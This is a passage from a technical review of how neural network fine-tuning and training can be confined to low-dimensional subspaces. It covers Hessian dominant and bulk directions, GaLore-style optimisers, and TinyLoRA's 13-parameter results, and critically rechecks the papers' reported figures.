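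Hwang and colleagues freeze U, the leading singular vectors on the input side of each weight matrix, and train a matrix B that maps them to the outputs, so the change to the matrix is UB. Layers with the same role share one B, which keeps the number of trained parameters low. Their theorem bounds the squared size of the weight change outside the chosen directions by an ideal low-rank error plus a term proportional to ε, the largest entry in the rotation of the singular vectors. This supports their choice of directions less than it appears to, because if the singular values stay the same, the whole squared change is only of order ε², and the bound would hold for almost any choice.

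Si and colleagues derive their method as a rescaling of the top singular vectors, but the version they run rescales the entries in the first 200 rows and columns of W. That block has no particular connection to the singular vectors, so the method does not test singular directions. This may be why a version aimed at the bottom directions scored almost as well, at 89.09.

Yu and colleagues train a matrix M that recombines 300 pretrained directions on each side, in the last two layers only. Whether they used the leading, middle or trailing directions made only a modest difference, and the number of directions and the choice of layers mattered more. This weakens the case that the leading directions are special.

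The number of directions also mattered in the larger models that Hwang and colleagues trained on maths problems. With 256 directions per matrix (5.37 million trained parameters), Gemma-2B solved 52.77% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 52.69% for full fine-tuning and 43.06% for a LoRA with 26 million parameters. With 32 directions (0.67 million parameters), it solved 41.32%.

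## Experiments that confine training to some directions or remove them

The directions for a subspace can also come from the curvature of the loss. At any point in training, the loss curves much more sharply along some directions than others, and the sharpest are the eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues. Finding them doesn't require a recorded training run, so they would be an attractive answer to claim (c) if training inside them worked. Experiments found that it does not, although Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer had suggested in 2018 that it might.

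### The gradient lies mostly in the steepest directions

The Hessian of a k-class classifier's loss usually has about k eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the directions perpendicular to it form the bulk. With ten classes, the dominant subspace has about ten dimensions and the bulk has all the others, often millions.

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the gradient g lies in the dominant subspace. If g_top is the part of g inside it, the share is

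‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

The experiments used a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, but the measurement used the gradient over the whole training set. The share started small and soon rose to nearly 1.

For a wider range of runs they used a test that needs less computation, the cosine between g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. They estimated that this cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector in the dominant subspace and close to zero for a random vector in the full space. The measured cosines were between 0.86 and 0.99, including 0.89 for a run with Adam and 0.86 for runs on random labels.

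They also checked whether the dominant subspace changes during training. After roughly the first hundred steps, the subspace at one step still overlapped substantially with the subspace much later, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly inside it. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors did not keep this overlap. The size of the dominant subspace depends on the task, and when they relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even, there were only two large eigenvalues.

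They reasoned that a small step −ηg changes the loss by about −η‖g‖², so if 95% of ‖g‖² lies in the dominant subspace, a step along g_top alone should achieve 95% of the decrease. They wrote that the results "seem to imply that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace". They did not run training using only g_top, and cautioned that doing so might change the curvature or make the subspace move.

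The inference is right in their solvable model, a linear classifier with two classes and so two weight vectors, θ₁ and θ₂, of d entries each. All the examples of the first class are at one point, μ₁, and all those of the second are at another, μ₂. The loss then depends on the weights only through (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₂, so 2d − 2 of the 2d directions in weight space leave it unchanged. The gradient always lies in the other two, and so does the whole training path. When they spread the examples slightly around the two points, the gradient still moved into the dominant subspace.

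In this model, the loss has no curvature or slope in the bulk directions. In a real network, the loss has little curvature in those directions but can still slope, and training can lower it a lot by moving a long way down a gentle slope.

### Training with only one part of each step

Song and colleagues ran the missing experiment on three small networks:

| Network | Training examples | Dimension of dominant subspace | Learning rate |
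|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 SST-2 reviews | 2 | 0.001 |

They trained each with SGD, in batches of 50, until the dominant part of the gradient averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length, or more than 90% of its squared length. Then they switched to one of two modified versions. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each step that lies in the dominant subspace, and Bulk-SGD keeps only the rest. Both recompute the eigenvectors at every step.

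With Dom-SGD, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. With Bulk-SGD, it fell as fast as with ordinary SGD, although each step had lost most of its length. Training was far from complete at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss and with the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet8. The same restriction stopped progress with full-batch gradient descent, momentum, Adam and sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat regions of the loss. In a preliminary test on the full MNIST dataset, Bulk-SGD matched ordinary SGD on test accuracy too.

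### How a gradient can point along a useless direction

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has only two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The gradient is (1000x, y). The loss is a long valley, steep in the x direction and shallow along its floor in the y direction. The dominant subspace is the x-axis.

If training starts at (1, 1) and uses the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.0001, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999. After 100 steps, x is about 0.00003 and y is 0.99. The point is then on the valley floor, and the gradient points almost entirely along y.

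SGD adds noise. In the example, each step picks at random one of two batches, whose losses are L + 100xy and L − 100xy. This moves x by an additional 0.01y in one direction or the other. These random moves balance the shrinking of x when x is typically about 0.023y. Although this is very close to the valley floor, the walls are so steep that the x part of the gradient is about 23 times the y part. At the point (0.01, 0.5), for instance, the gradient is (10, 0.5), and 99.9% of its length lies along x.

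The x part of a step lowers the loss, so the first-order argument is correct for a single step, but the next random kick raises the loss again. Over many steps the loss falls only because y shrinks. Each step cuts y by 0.01% and the loss by about 0.02%, so y takes 10,000 steps to drop to 37% of its starting value. Dom-SGD never changes y, so the loss stays at the same level while x keeps jittering.

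The toy model explains the failure of Dom-SGD better than the success of Bulk-SGD. In the model, Bulk-SGD would freeze x at its value at the switch, so the x part of the loss, on average about a third of the total, would remain. In the real networks that part must shrink, perhaps because the steep directions turn as the weights move.

Further experiments on the MNIST network support noise as the cause of the alignment. After 20,000 steps of SGD, Song and colleagues switched to gradient descent on the full training set. The share of the gradient's length in the dominant subspace fell almost at once from near 1 to near 0, and in another run the opposite switch made it jump back up. Smaller batches and added noise both increased this share. Yet SGD and gradient descent followed almost the same path from the same starting weights. Noise also explains why Gur-Ari and colleagues found the alignment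 with the gradient of the whole training set. They measured that gradient at weights that SGD's noise had already moved slightly up the valley walls.

At large learning rates, the gradient aligns with the dominant subspace even without noise. A step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature across the valley. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In the MNIST network with η = 0.1, the largest eigenvalue rose to about 20, which is 2/η, and stayed near that value while the weights bounced between the valley's walls. The gradient pointed across the valley, but steps in that direction again did not lower the loss.

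Momentum helps for a related reason. Steps that go back and forth cancel in its running average, while steps in a consistent direction add up. On the MNIST network, momentum raised the effective learning rate from 0.01 to 0.10 in the bulk and lowered it to 0.0012 in the dominant subspace.

### Taking larger steps in the bulk

If the dominant part of each step is mostly wasted, one could remove it and take larger steps along the rest. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, tried Bulk-SGD as a training method in its own right, from the first step. These are the test accuracies of a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with the Hessian estimated from 5,000 images:

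| Learning rate | Ordinary SGD | 1 direction removed | 10 directions removed | 20 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.67% | 39.46% | 38.55% | 37.57% |
| 0.05 | 39.67% | 39.60% | 38.38% | 35.88% |
| 0.1 | 40.84% | 40.81% | 39.53% | 32.52% |

At the small learning rate, Bulk-SGD is nearly as good as ordinary SGD, but at larger ones it becomes unstable. With the Hessian estimated from only 500 images, one run with 20 directions removed ended at 18.05%. The largest eigenvalues rise and then level off in ordinary training, but with Bulk-SGD they kept rising, and the gradient grew instead of shrinking.

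The steps in the dominant subspace therefore seem useful after all, because they keep the valley from getting steeper. Zakarin and Singh also scaled the two parts of each step separately. Larger bulk steps gave the lowest training loss, but test accuracy was highest when the dominant part was relatively large, so training loss alone is not enough to judge these methods.

The method in *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the dominant part, but typically halves it and multiplies the bulk part by two to four. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100, it reached the same test accuracy in 50 epochs as ordinary training did in 200. On a language model with 72 million weights, it reached a validation loss of 2.49 after 50,000 steps, whereas AdamW reached 2.54 after 100,000.

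Storing the dominant directions raised BSFA's memory use per graphics processor from 10.2 to 18.2 gigabytes. When AdamW used 17.6 gigabytes to process larger batches at once, it finished its 100,000 steps in 9.3 hours, compared with 5.9 hours for BSFA, so BSFA was about 1.6 times as fast for similar memory. Compressing the stored directions to four bits cut memory use to 11.5 gigabytes but raised the loss to 2.54. Training diverged when Zhou and colleagues left the normalisation layers out of BSFA, which again suggests that unchecked movement in the steep directions is destabilising.

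All of these experiments train networks from random weights. It is an open question whether the same split appears when a large pretrained model is fine-tuned. For language models, even the size of the dominant subspace is unclear. It can't be inferred from the number of classes, because the classes are tens of thousands of word pieces. Zhou and colleagues assume a few tens of directions.

### Another subspace called the bulk

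Belrose and Scherlis (2024) use the word "bulk" differently in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*. They study how the trained weights would change if the starting weights were slightly different. They describe this with the training Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each final weight and one column for each starting weight. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small changes to the starting weights.

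Belrose and Scherlis computed the Jacobian of the final weights with respect to the starting weights for a network of 4,810 weights that classifies small images of digits. About 500 of the Jacobian's singular values were above 1, so training magnified changes to the starting weights along those directions. Around 750 were below 1, so training shrank changes along those directions. About 3,000 were almost exactly 1, and the corresponding directions at the start and end of training were nearly identical, so training left changes along them almost unchanged. The paper calls these 3,000 directions the bulk.

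They then trained the network in the form θ0 + Pz. Training inside their bulk made no progress unless the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, more than the bulk itself has. Training in about 300 of the directions that training shrinks worked well.

Training fails in the bulk of Belrose and Scherlis but succeeds in the bulk of Song and colleagues. These results are consistent because the two papers define the bulk differently. Song and colleagues' bulk is everything except the ten or so steepest directions. In this network it would have 4,800 dimensions, including nearly all of the 3,000 dead directions along with the useful ones.

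Belrose and Scherlis's result bears only weakly on claim (a). The weights barely moved along the dead directions, which leaves the path up to about 1,800 dimensions, far more than a few dozen but far fewer than 4,810. The dead directions were similar for different random starts and even for shuffled labels, while training on images of random noise produced hardly any. Moving the weights along them had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images. This roughly matches the linear theory, in which training never moves the weights in directions that leave the outputs on the training data unchanged. Computing the matrix takes a great deal of processor time for larger networks. For LeNet-5, with 61,706 weights, the singular values alone took hundreds of processor-days.

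### Steep directions and the main directions of a path

The experiments of Song and colleagues show that, at least for small networks, training only in the steepest directions of the loss at the current weights is not enough. This rules out the dominant subspace, which these directions span, as an answer to claim (c). It does not refute the low-dimensional landscape hypothesis, because the principal directions of a recorded path differ from the steepest directions.

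The difference is extreme in the two-weight example. Suppose we run SGD for 20,000 steps, record all the positions and apply PCA. During the run, y falls from 1 to 0.14, while x drops to near 0 within a few dozen steps and then jitters. The first principal direction is very nearly the y-axis and accounts for about 99% of the variance. It is perpendicular to the dominant subspace, and training along it works. Song and colleagues make the same point about the 15-dimensional subspace in which Li, Tan and colleagues trained ResNet8, and they also see no conflict with the experiments on random subspaces.

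PCA can also find the steep directions when applied to the steps instead of the positions. BSFA avoids computing Hessian eigenvectors by taking the leading principal directions of the last few dozen steps. On a small transformer, these were nearly the same as the top two Hessian eigenvectors, and finding them took 0.12 seconds instead of 10.28. In the two-weight example, more than 99.9% of the variance of the steps lies along x, because the steps are much larger across the valley than along it. The steps along x go back and forth and almost cancel out, so the positions spread out along y.

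Anyone who extracts a subspace from training therefore needs to know whether it mainly captures jitter or progress. A short window of updates, or a few checkpoints from a noisy stretch at a constant learning rate, may mainly capture jitter. Checkpoints from a whole run mainly capture progress, though the main direction of progress can change during the run, as it did in Xu's transformer.

### Optimisers that keep re-estimating a gradient subspace

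Another family of methods neither fixes a subspace for the whole run nor uses the Hessian. It began with *GaLore* (2024), whose purpose is to save memory. Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, that makes 2mn numbers. GaLore works as follows:

1. Every T steps, compute the SVD of the matrix's current gradient G and keep the r leading directions on its output side as the columns of a matrix P.
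2. At each step, reduce the gradient to PᵀG, which has r rows instead of m.
3. Run Adam on this smaller matrix, and multiply the result by P to get the change to the weights.

*GaLore 2* (2025) gives the storage as 2nr numbers for the running averages and mr for P. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix and r = 128, the total is about 790,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million.

At any moment, GaLore lets the weights of this matrix move in 128 × 2,048, or about 262,000, independent directions, whereas a trajectory subspace has a few dozen. Because P changes every T steps, the total change can also have full rank. With the largest possible r, GaLore follows the same path as ordinary training, whereas LoRA changes the path at any rank. GaLore's success is therefore not evidence for claim (b), and neither was the success of redrawn random directions.

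*Fira* (2024) argues that GaLore gives worse results because it discards the part of the gradient that lies outside the subspace. *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (2025) gives an example, a linear regression with the Muon optimiser, in which GaLore fails to converge but a corrected version does.

Several successors are designed to track the subspace as it changes. *SubTrack++* (2025) adjusts the old subspace instead of computing a new one, though its convergence proof assumes that the subspace never changes. Subspace-Momentum, by Nguyen and Nguyen, applies momentum inside a small subspace and plain SGD outside it, so it discards no part of the gradient.

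The most recent method, *Ori*, builds on the observation that the subspace drifts slowly. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 60 million weights and compared the leading gradient directions ten steps apart, using a score that is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. After the early phase of training, the score stayed between 0.55 and 0.75, well above the score for random subspaces. Ori therefore moves the previous directions slightly towards the latest gradients at short intervals.

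On a language model with a billion weights, Ori closed as much as 69.3% of the gap between the best earlier low-rank optimisers and full Adam. When fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with r set to 4 or 8, it did best in 10 of 16 comparisons.

### Whether there is a subspace to follow

Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, tested the assumption behind these methods and reached a different conclusion. While training Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, Thomas compared the subspaces before and after each GaLore refresh, 50 steps apart. When the directions of the two subspaces were paired as closely as possible, the cosines of the angles between the pairs averaged below 0.07, so each refresh replaced the subspace with a nearly perpendicular one.

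Almost all of the subspace's apparent movement over 50 steps was noise from the choice of examples. Thomas tested this by splitting a single batch of text into two halves and computing the subspace from each half at the same training step. For the 160-million-weight version of Pythia and r = 128, the average cosine between the subspaces from the two halves was 0.47, compared with 0.45 between subspaces a full refresh interval apart. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were the same in both halves.

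The reason is that only a few of the gradient's singular values, up to about 20, are large, and the rest decline smoothly. Near the 128th, each is only about 0.5% larger than the next, so a slight change to the gradient can mix up their directions. A cut at 128 therefore picks a somewhat arbitrary set.

Using more text does not fix this. If the small singular values were pure noise, they would shrink with the square root of the number of batches, but they shrank only with about the fourth root. Thomas concludes that they are mostly real signal, spread thinly over many directions. The same test on ten language models with 70 million to 8 billion weights gave average cosines between 0.31 and 0.55. Within the Pythia family, larger models had fewer reproducible directions, with about 50 in the smallest and 21 in the one with 6.9 billion weights.

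The disagreement with Luo and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their score averages squared cosines, and a squared cosine is never larger than the cosine, so their average cosine was at least 0.55, which is higher than most of Thomas's values. But their model was smaller than any Thomas tested, the steps were only ten apart, and some of their subspaces had only 8 or 32 directions, which are likely to be the reproducible ones.

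Their measurement also lacks a same-step comparison. Scores would stay steadily above chance even without slow drift if some directions were fixed and the rest changed with every batch. Thomas's evidence is stronger on this point, although its same-step comparisons come from saved checkpoints, not from the billion-weight run in which the turnover was almost complete.

GaLore can work without a stable subspace because it only needs to capture much of each gradient. Suppose a gradient has 768 directions, of which 20 carry half of the squared length and the other 748 share the rest equally. A subspace that contains those 20 and any 108 of the others captures 50% + 50% × 108/748, or 57%, of the squared length. In Thomas's billion-weight run, GaLore kept capturing 67 to 73% of the gradient's squared length while its subspace changed almost completely at every refresh. The changes may help, since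 a later subspace can include directions that an earlier one left out.

The cost falls on Adam's running averages. At the default setting, the average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps, but with a refresh every 160 steps, most of it describes directions that GaLore no longer uses. Thomas compared two remedies, converting the averages to the new directions at each refresh and shortening the memory to about 100 steps. The final perplexities of the billion-weight model, where lower is better, were:

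| Running averages at a refresh | Memory of 1,000 steps | Memory of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 22.07 | 19.28 |
| Converted to the new directions | 18.73 | 16.92 |

The second row uses an existing optimiser, LDAdam, which also adds back the parts of the gradient that earlier steps discarded, so the conversion may not account for the whole gain. Ori also converts its averages, and some of its advantage over GaLore may come from that rather than from following the subspace. Averaging the subspace over as many as 10,000 steps did not help. The subspace still changed almost as much at each refresh, and perplexity stayed within 0.36 points across the averaging windows.

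Thomas's result and GaLore's success both concern the rank of the gradient in each weight matrix, so neither shows whether a training path is low-dimensional.

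## How many free parameters current language models need

The counts so far range from 40 coordinates for an image classifier to 384 for BERT's encoder, with 207 for RoBERTa-Large. They can't be compared directly, because each depends on what the experimenters accepted as success and which trained parameters they counted.

BERT-base with a frozen encoder illustrates the threshold problem. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, full fine-tuning reached 91.95% on SST-2, so the d90 threshold, 90% of the full score, is 82.8%. The frozen encoder already scored 88.81%. On QQP the threshold is 82.0%, and the frozen encoder scored 84.48%. By this criterion, the encoder needs no free parameters for either task. If the criterion is instead 90% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the frozen encoder, even 32 trajectory directions per layer are not enough for either task.

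Aghajanyan and colleagues measured a d90 of 8,030 for the same model on QQP with the same threshold, but they counted the embeddings and the classification head, which Zhang and colleagues trained freely and did not count.

The frozen directions can also hold much of the answer, as those from a finished run do and random ones do not.

### TinyLoRA

Models that write out their answers need no new classification head, which removes one source of confusion. The smallest count for such a model that comes with a large reported gain is the 13 of Morris and colleagues. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on LoRA-XS, which takes the singular value decomposition of each pretrained weight matrix W, keeps the r strongest directions on each side, and trains only a small r-by-r matrix R between them. TinyLoRA replaces R with a mixture of u fixed random matrices and trains only the proportions:

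W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the pretrained matrix, the P's are random, and training changes only v. Morris and colleagues use r = 2. Suppose a matrix has leading singular values of 10 and 5, its one random matrix P has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 2), and training sets v to 0.02. The strengths along the two leading directions then rise to 10.2 and 5.2, and the directions mix slightly. TinyLoRA can therefore strengthen or weaken what the matrix already does most strongly, but it cannot make the matrix respond to an entirely new pattern.

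The change to the weights is linear in v, so TinyLoRA is a case of θ0 + Pz with a flat, fixed subspace, unlike LoRA. Choosing the directions requires no information about the task.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one free parameter per matrix makes 196. Sharing one parameter among each group of 16 matrices reduces the total to 13. Sharing worked better among matrices at a similar depth than among matrices with the same role. For a given total number of parameters, it was better to reduce each matrix to one parameter before sharing any. Raising r above 2 made the results worse.

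### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

Morris and colleagues trained these few numbers with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to predict the next word of GSM8K's written solutions. The reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If three of four attempts are correct, training makes those three more likely and the other one less likely. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, that problem doesn't change the parameters. They made three passes over about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, tried seven learning rates, and kept the best one for each number of parameters.

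| Trained numbers | GSM8K, reinforcement learning | GSM8K, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

In a separate experiment they used reinforcement learning on 8,523 hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested the models on six maths benchmarks. These are the average scores, with the share of the improvement from full fine-tuning that each run recovered:

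| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% | 37.2 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | not tested | |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

The Instruct model needs 13 free parameters to reach 90% of the full score, but 392 to reach 90% of the improvement. The Math model needs 100,352 to reach 90% of the full score, and no small count in the table gives it 90% of the improvement. With 196 parameters, it scored 62.0 on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, slightly below the 63.6 it scored without training.

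The average weights every benchmark equally, though one has only 30 problems and another 40. These two benchmarks account for about 6.2 of the 9.8 points that the Instruct model gained with 13 free parameters.

Morris and colleagues also find that larger models need fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned performance, and suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful. But larger models also start closer to that threshold. In their table, the 7B model has 96% of its fully fine-tuned score on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, while the 3B model has 87%.

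### What the untrained model scores

According to the paper's text, training 13 parameters raises Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score by 15 points from an untrained 76%. The table, however, lists untrained scores of 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the 3B version, which would make the gain 3.6 points.

Other passages suggest that the text and the table come from different test set-ups, although a copying error would be the simplest explanation. In one ablation, training brings the 3B model to about 70%, which is reported as an improvement of more than ten points, yet the table lists 76.0% for the same model without any training. The 15-point gain may therefore be real within the team's own set-up, but some of it could come from learning the answer format that set-up requires.

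A different problem is that the table by Morris and colleagues appears to label results from base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, as Instruct results. Its rows for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from the SimpleRL-Zoo project (Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained base models. The table lists the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B at 88.2% on GSM8K and 64.6% on MATH-500. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same scores for the base version, 88.0% and 64.0%. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% for the Instruct version on 320 GSM8K training problems.

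The untrained row therefore probably describes the base model. If the trained rows describe the Instruct model, the rise from 40.3 to 50.1 includes the earlier gains from instruction tuning, and the 66% and 87% are not shares of a single model's improvement. The Math model's untrained scores are within a few points of those Kulkarni and colleagues measured, so the weaker result is probably more reliable.

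### A test on ten models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained TinyLoRA on ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and compared each model's score with its score before the training. All the adapted matrices shared one short vector v, but each had its own random matrices.

They measured accuracy in two ways. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, while sampling picks words at random according to their probabilities. The difference turns out to be important. These are the changes for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO on MATH:

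| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score) | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | +8.4 | −1.1 | +7.5 | −0.1 |
| 16 | +14.8 | +0.7 | +14.8 | +4.6 |

Training four parameters made the model's sampled answers much more accurate but did not improve its most likely answers. The simplest explanation is that training made the model less random. That is useful, but it requires learning much less than mathematics does, which would explain why four parameters were enough.

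Training four free parameters on the harder MATH problems raised the score on MATH-500, evaluated with sampling, by 6.9 points, and training 256 raised it by 16.9. Training an ordinary LoRA with 81 million free parameters raised it by 28.5, so training 256 parameters achieved 59% of the LoRA's improvement.

Training up to four numbers had little effect on other model families, changing the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on either benchmark. Llama and Mistral still had room to improve, since a large LoRA raised their greedy GSM8K scores by about 19 points. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models need roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and mentioned that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

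GRPO could be the problem, because the model learns nothing when all four attempts at a problem fail, as they usually do on hard problems. For Llama, Mistral and the DeepSeek models, between 83% and 97% of groups of four attempts gave no signal. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients. It tests a setting of v on a batch of problems, then chooses the next setting using a statistical model fitted to all the results so far. When v had up to four numbers, this worked as well as GRPO or better with about 30% of the computation, but it found no larger improvement on Llama, Mistral or DeepSeek-7B. A four-dimensional TinyLoRA subspace therefore probably doesn't contain a much better version of these models, at least within the range they searched.

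They also found a practical problem with the claim that an update fits in 26 bytes. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and different graphics processors produce different signs, which changes TinyLoRA's subspace. Someone who receives 13 numbers and a random seed may therefore rebuild a different model. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by saving the singular vectors with each trained model.

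### A bound that works

TinyLoRA's directions do not depend on the training problems, so it meets a condition of the generalisation bound that rules out directions extracted from a run on the same problems. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each and 7,500 problems, the simplified formula from the section on random subspaces gives

ε = √((13 × 11.1 + 3.0) / 15,000) ≈ 0.10

The accuracy on new problems is then probably no more than about ten percentage points below the accuracy on the training problems. The same formula gave a limit of 79 points for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, which is too loose to be useful. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because the paper's compression-based bounds need far fewer free parameters than LoRA has. The bound fails if the pretrained model has already seen the training problems, which is a real possibility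 with Qwen.

### Why supervised training might need more numbers

Morris and colleagues propose an explanation based on information. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, so the only new information is whether each one was right, at most one bit per attempt. Over repeated attempts, training keeps rewarding features that lead to correct answers, while the effects of accidental ones, such as a turn of phrase, cancel out.

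In supervised training, the loss counts every word of the written solution equally, so the model has to learn the author's phrasing and layout along with the reasoning. A model with 13 free parameters can't learn all of that.

Thinking Machines make nearly the same argument. They estimate that a training text contains about one bit per word piece, whereas a policy-gradient method such as GRPO yields about one bit per attempt, regardless of the attempt's length. In their MATH experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million free parameters, which is more than enough to store that information.

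The argument explains well why a rank-1 LoRA is enough, but explains less well why 13 parameters are. The GSM8K runs included about 90,000 attempts, which provided up to 90,000 bits, while 13 numbers of 16 bits hold 208 bits, so nearly all the available information must have been unnecessary. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. The results with sampling and greedy decoding fit this explanation well.

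The size of the gap is also hard to explain by counting bits. If a GSM8K solution has 100 tokens, supervised training provides about 100 bits per problem, while reinforcement learning with twelve attempts provides 12. Supervised training therefore provides about eight times as many bits, but Morris and colleagues report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large.

The source of the training text may also account for part of it. The supervised solutions were written by other people, in a style unlike the model's own, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own text. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would separate the effect of the method from that of the text. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this might change the results, but they did not run the experiment.

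### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines tested when LoRA can match the performance of full fine-tuning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate each time. In supervised training, they compared the loss, which is more sensitive than a benchmark score.

At first, LoRAs of every rank learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRAs then fell behind, and lower ranks did so sooner. They kept learning, but more slowly. Thinking Machines conclude that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as its capacity exceeds the information in the dataset, which they think is true of most fine-tuning in practice. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

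For Llama-3.1-8B, 3 million free parameters are enough for this kind of training, while training only four TinyLoRA parameters achieves almost nothing. The minimum is somewhere between the two.

LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices it is applied to. It did worse with about 250 million parameters in the attention matrices than with 240 million in the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. Adding LoRA to the attention matrices as well did not improve results further. Thinking Machines suggest, based on the kernel theory of fine-tuning, that the layers with the most weights contribute most to the kernel, so leaving them out changes the course of training. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning at every rank, so this penalty does not come from having too few parameters.

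### Random changes that improve a model

It seems less surprising that thirteen numbers can be enough if many small changes to a pretrained model improve it. *Neural Thickets* tests this by adding random noise to all the weights and measuring how often the score rises by at least a given margin. In the Qwen2.5 family, this happened more often in larger models. The changes that helped most with one task tended to harm performance on others.

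The paper turns this into a training method called RandOpt. It tries, for example, 5,000 random changes, keeps the best 50, and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion weights. However, running 50 models takes 50 times as much compute as running one, and some of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

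Choosing 50 changes out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits, which is similarly small to TinyLoRA's 208 bits. In both cases, training mostly selects from what is already available near the pretrained weights.

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) argues that random search works because small weight changes have roughly linear effects. If so, about half of all small random changes should improve any task on which the model isn't already at a peak, because reversing a harmful change gives a helpful one. This would explain why improvements are common, but not why some are so large, which the paper leaves open.

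Liang and colleagues studied evolution strategies, which fine-tune a model by trying N random changes at each step and moving the weights by an average of the changes, weighted by their scores:

θ ← θ + (α/Nσ) · Σ r_k ε_k

Here ε_k is a random change, σ its scale, r_k the resulting score and α the step size. About 30 changes per step are enough for models with billions of weights. Liang and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't have to search in billions of dimensions, because a small number of sharply curved directions govern improvement, and this number does not grow in proportion to model size.

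To test this, they drew 240 random changes for Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and calculated how good the best of N changes would be on average. The curves levelled off at around N = 30 to 40 for every model size.

This is weak evidence for their hypothesis. As they point out, the best of N random draws levels off as N grows for almost any distribution. For a normal distribution, going from 30 draws to 50 raises the expected best from 2.0 to 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the model. Liang and colleagues also picked the best change using the same 320 problems they scored it on. If a change flipped 20 answers, each equally likely to get better or worse, luck would give its score a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, and the best of 30 such changes would look almost three points better on average.

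Their data also conflict with the steady rise with model size in *Neural Thickets*. With noise of the same scale, 0.001, the share of changes that improved the GSM8K score was 0% for the 0.5B model, 44% for 1.5B, 29% for 3B and 11% for 7B. The largest models had little room to improve on GSM8K, which may explain the decline, but the other two tasks showed no steady rise either. Experiments by Song and colleagues give another reason to doubt that training depends mainly on sharply curved directions. Training stalled when confined to the sharpest directions, though those were small networks trained from scratch.

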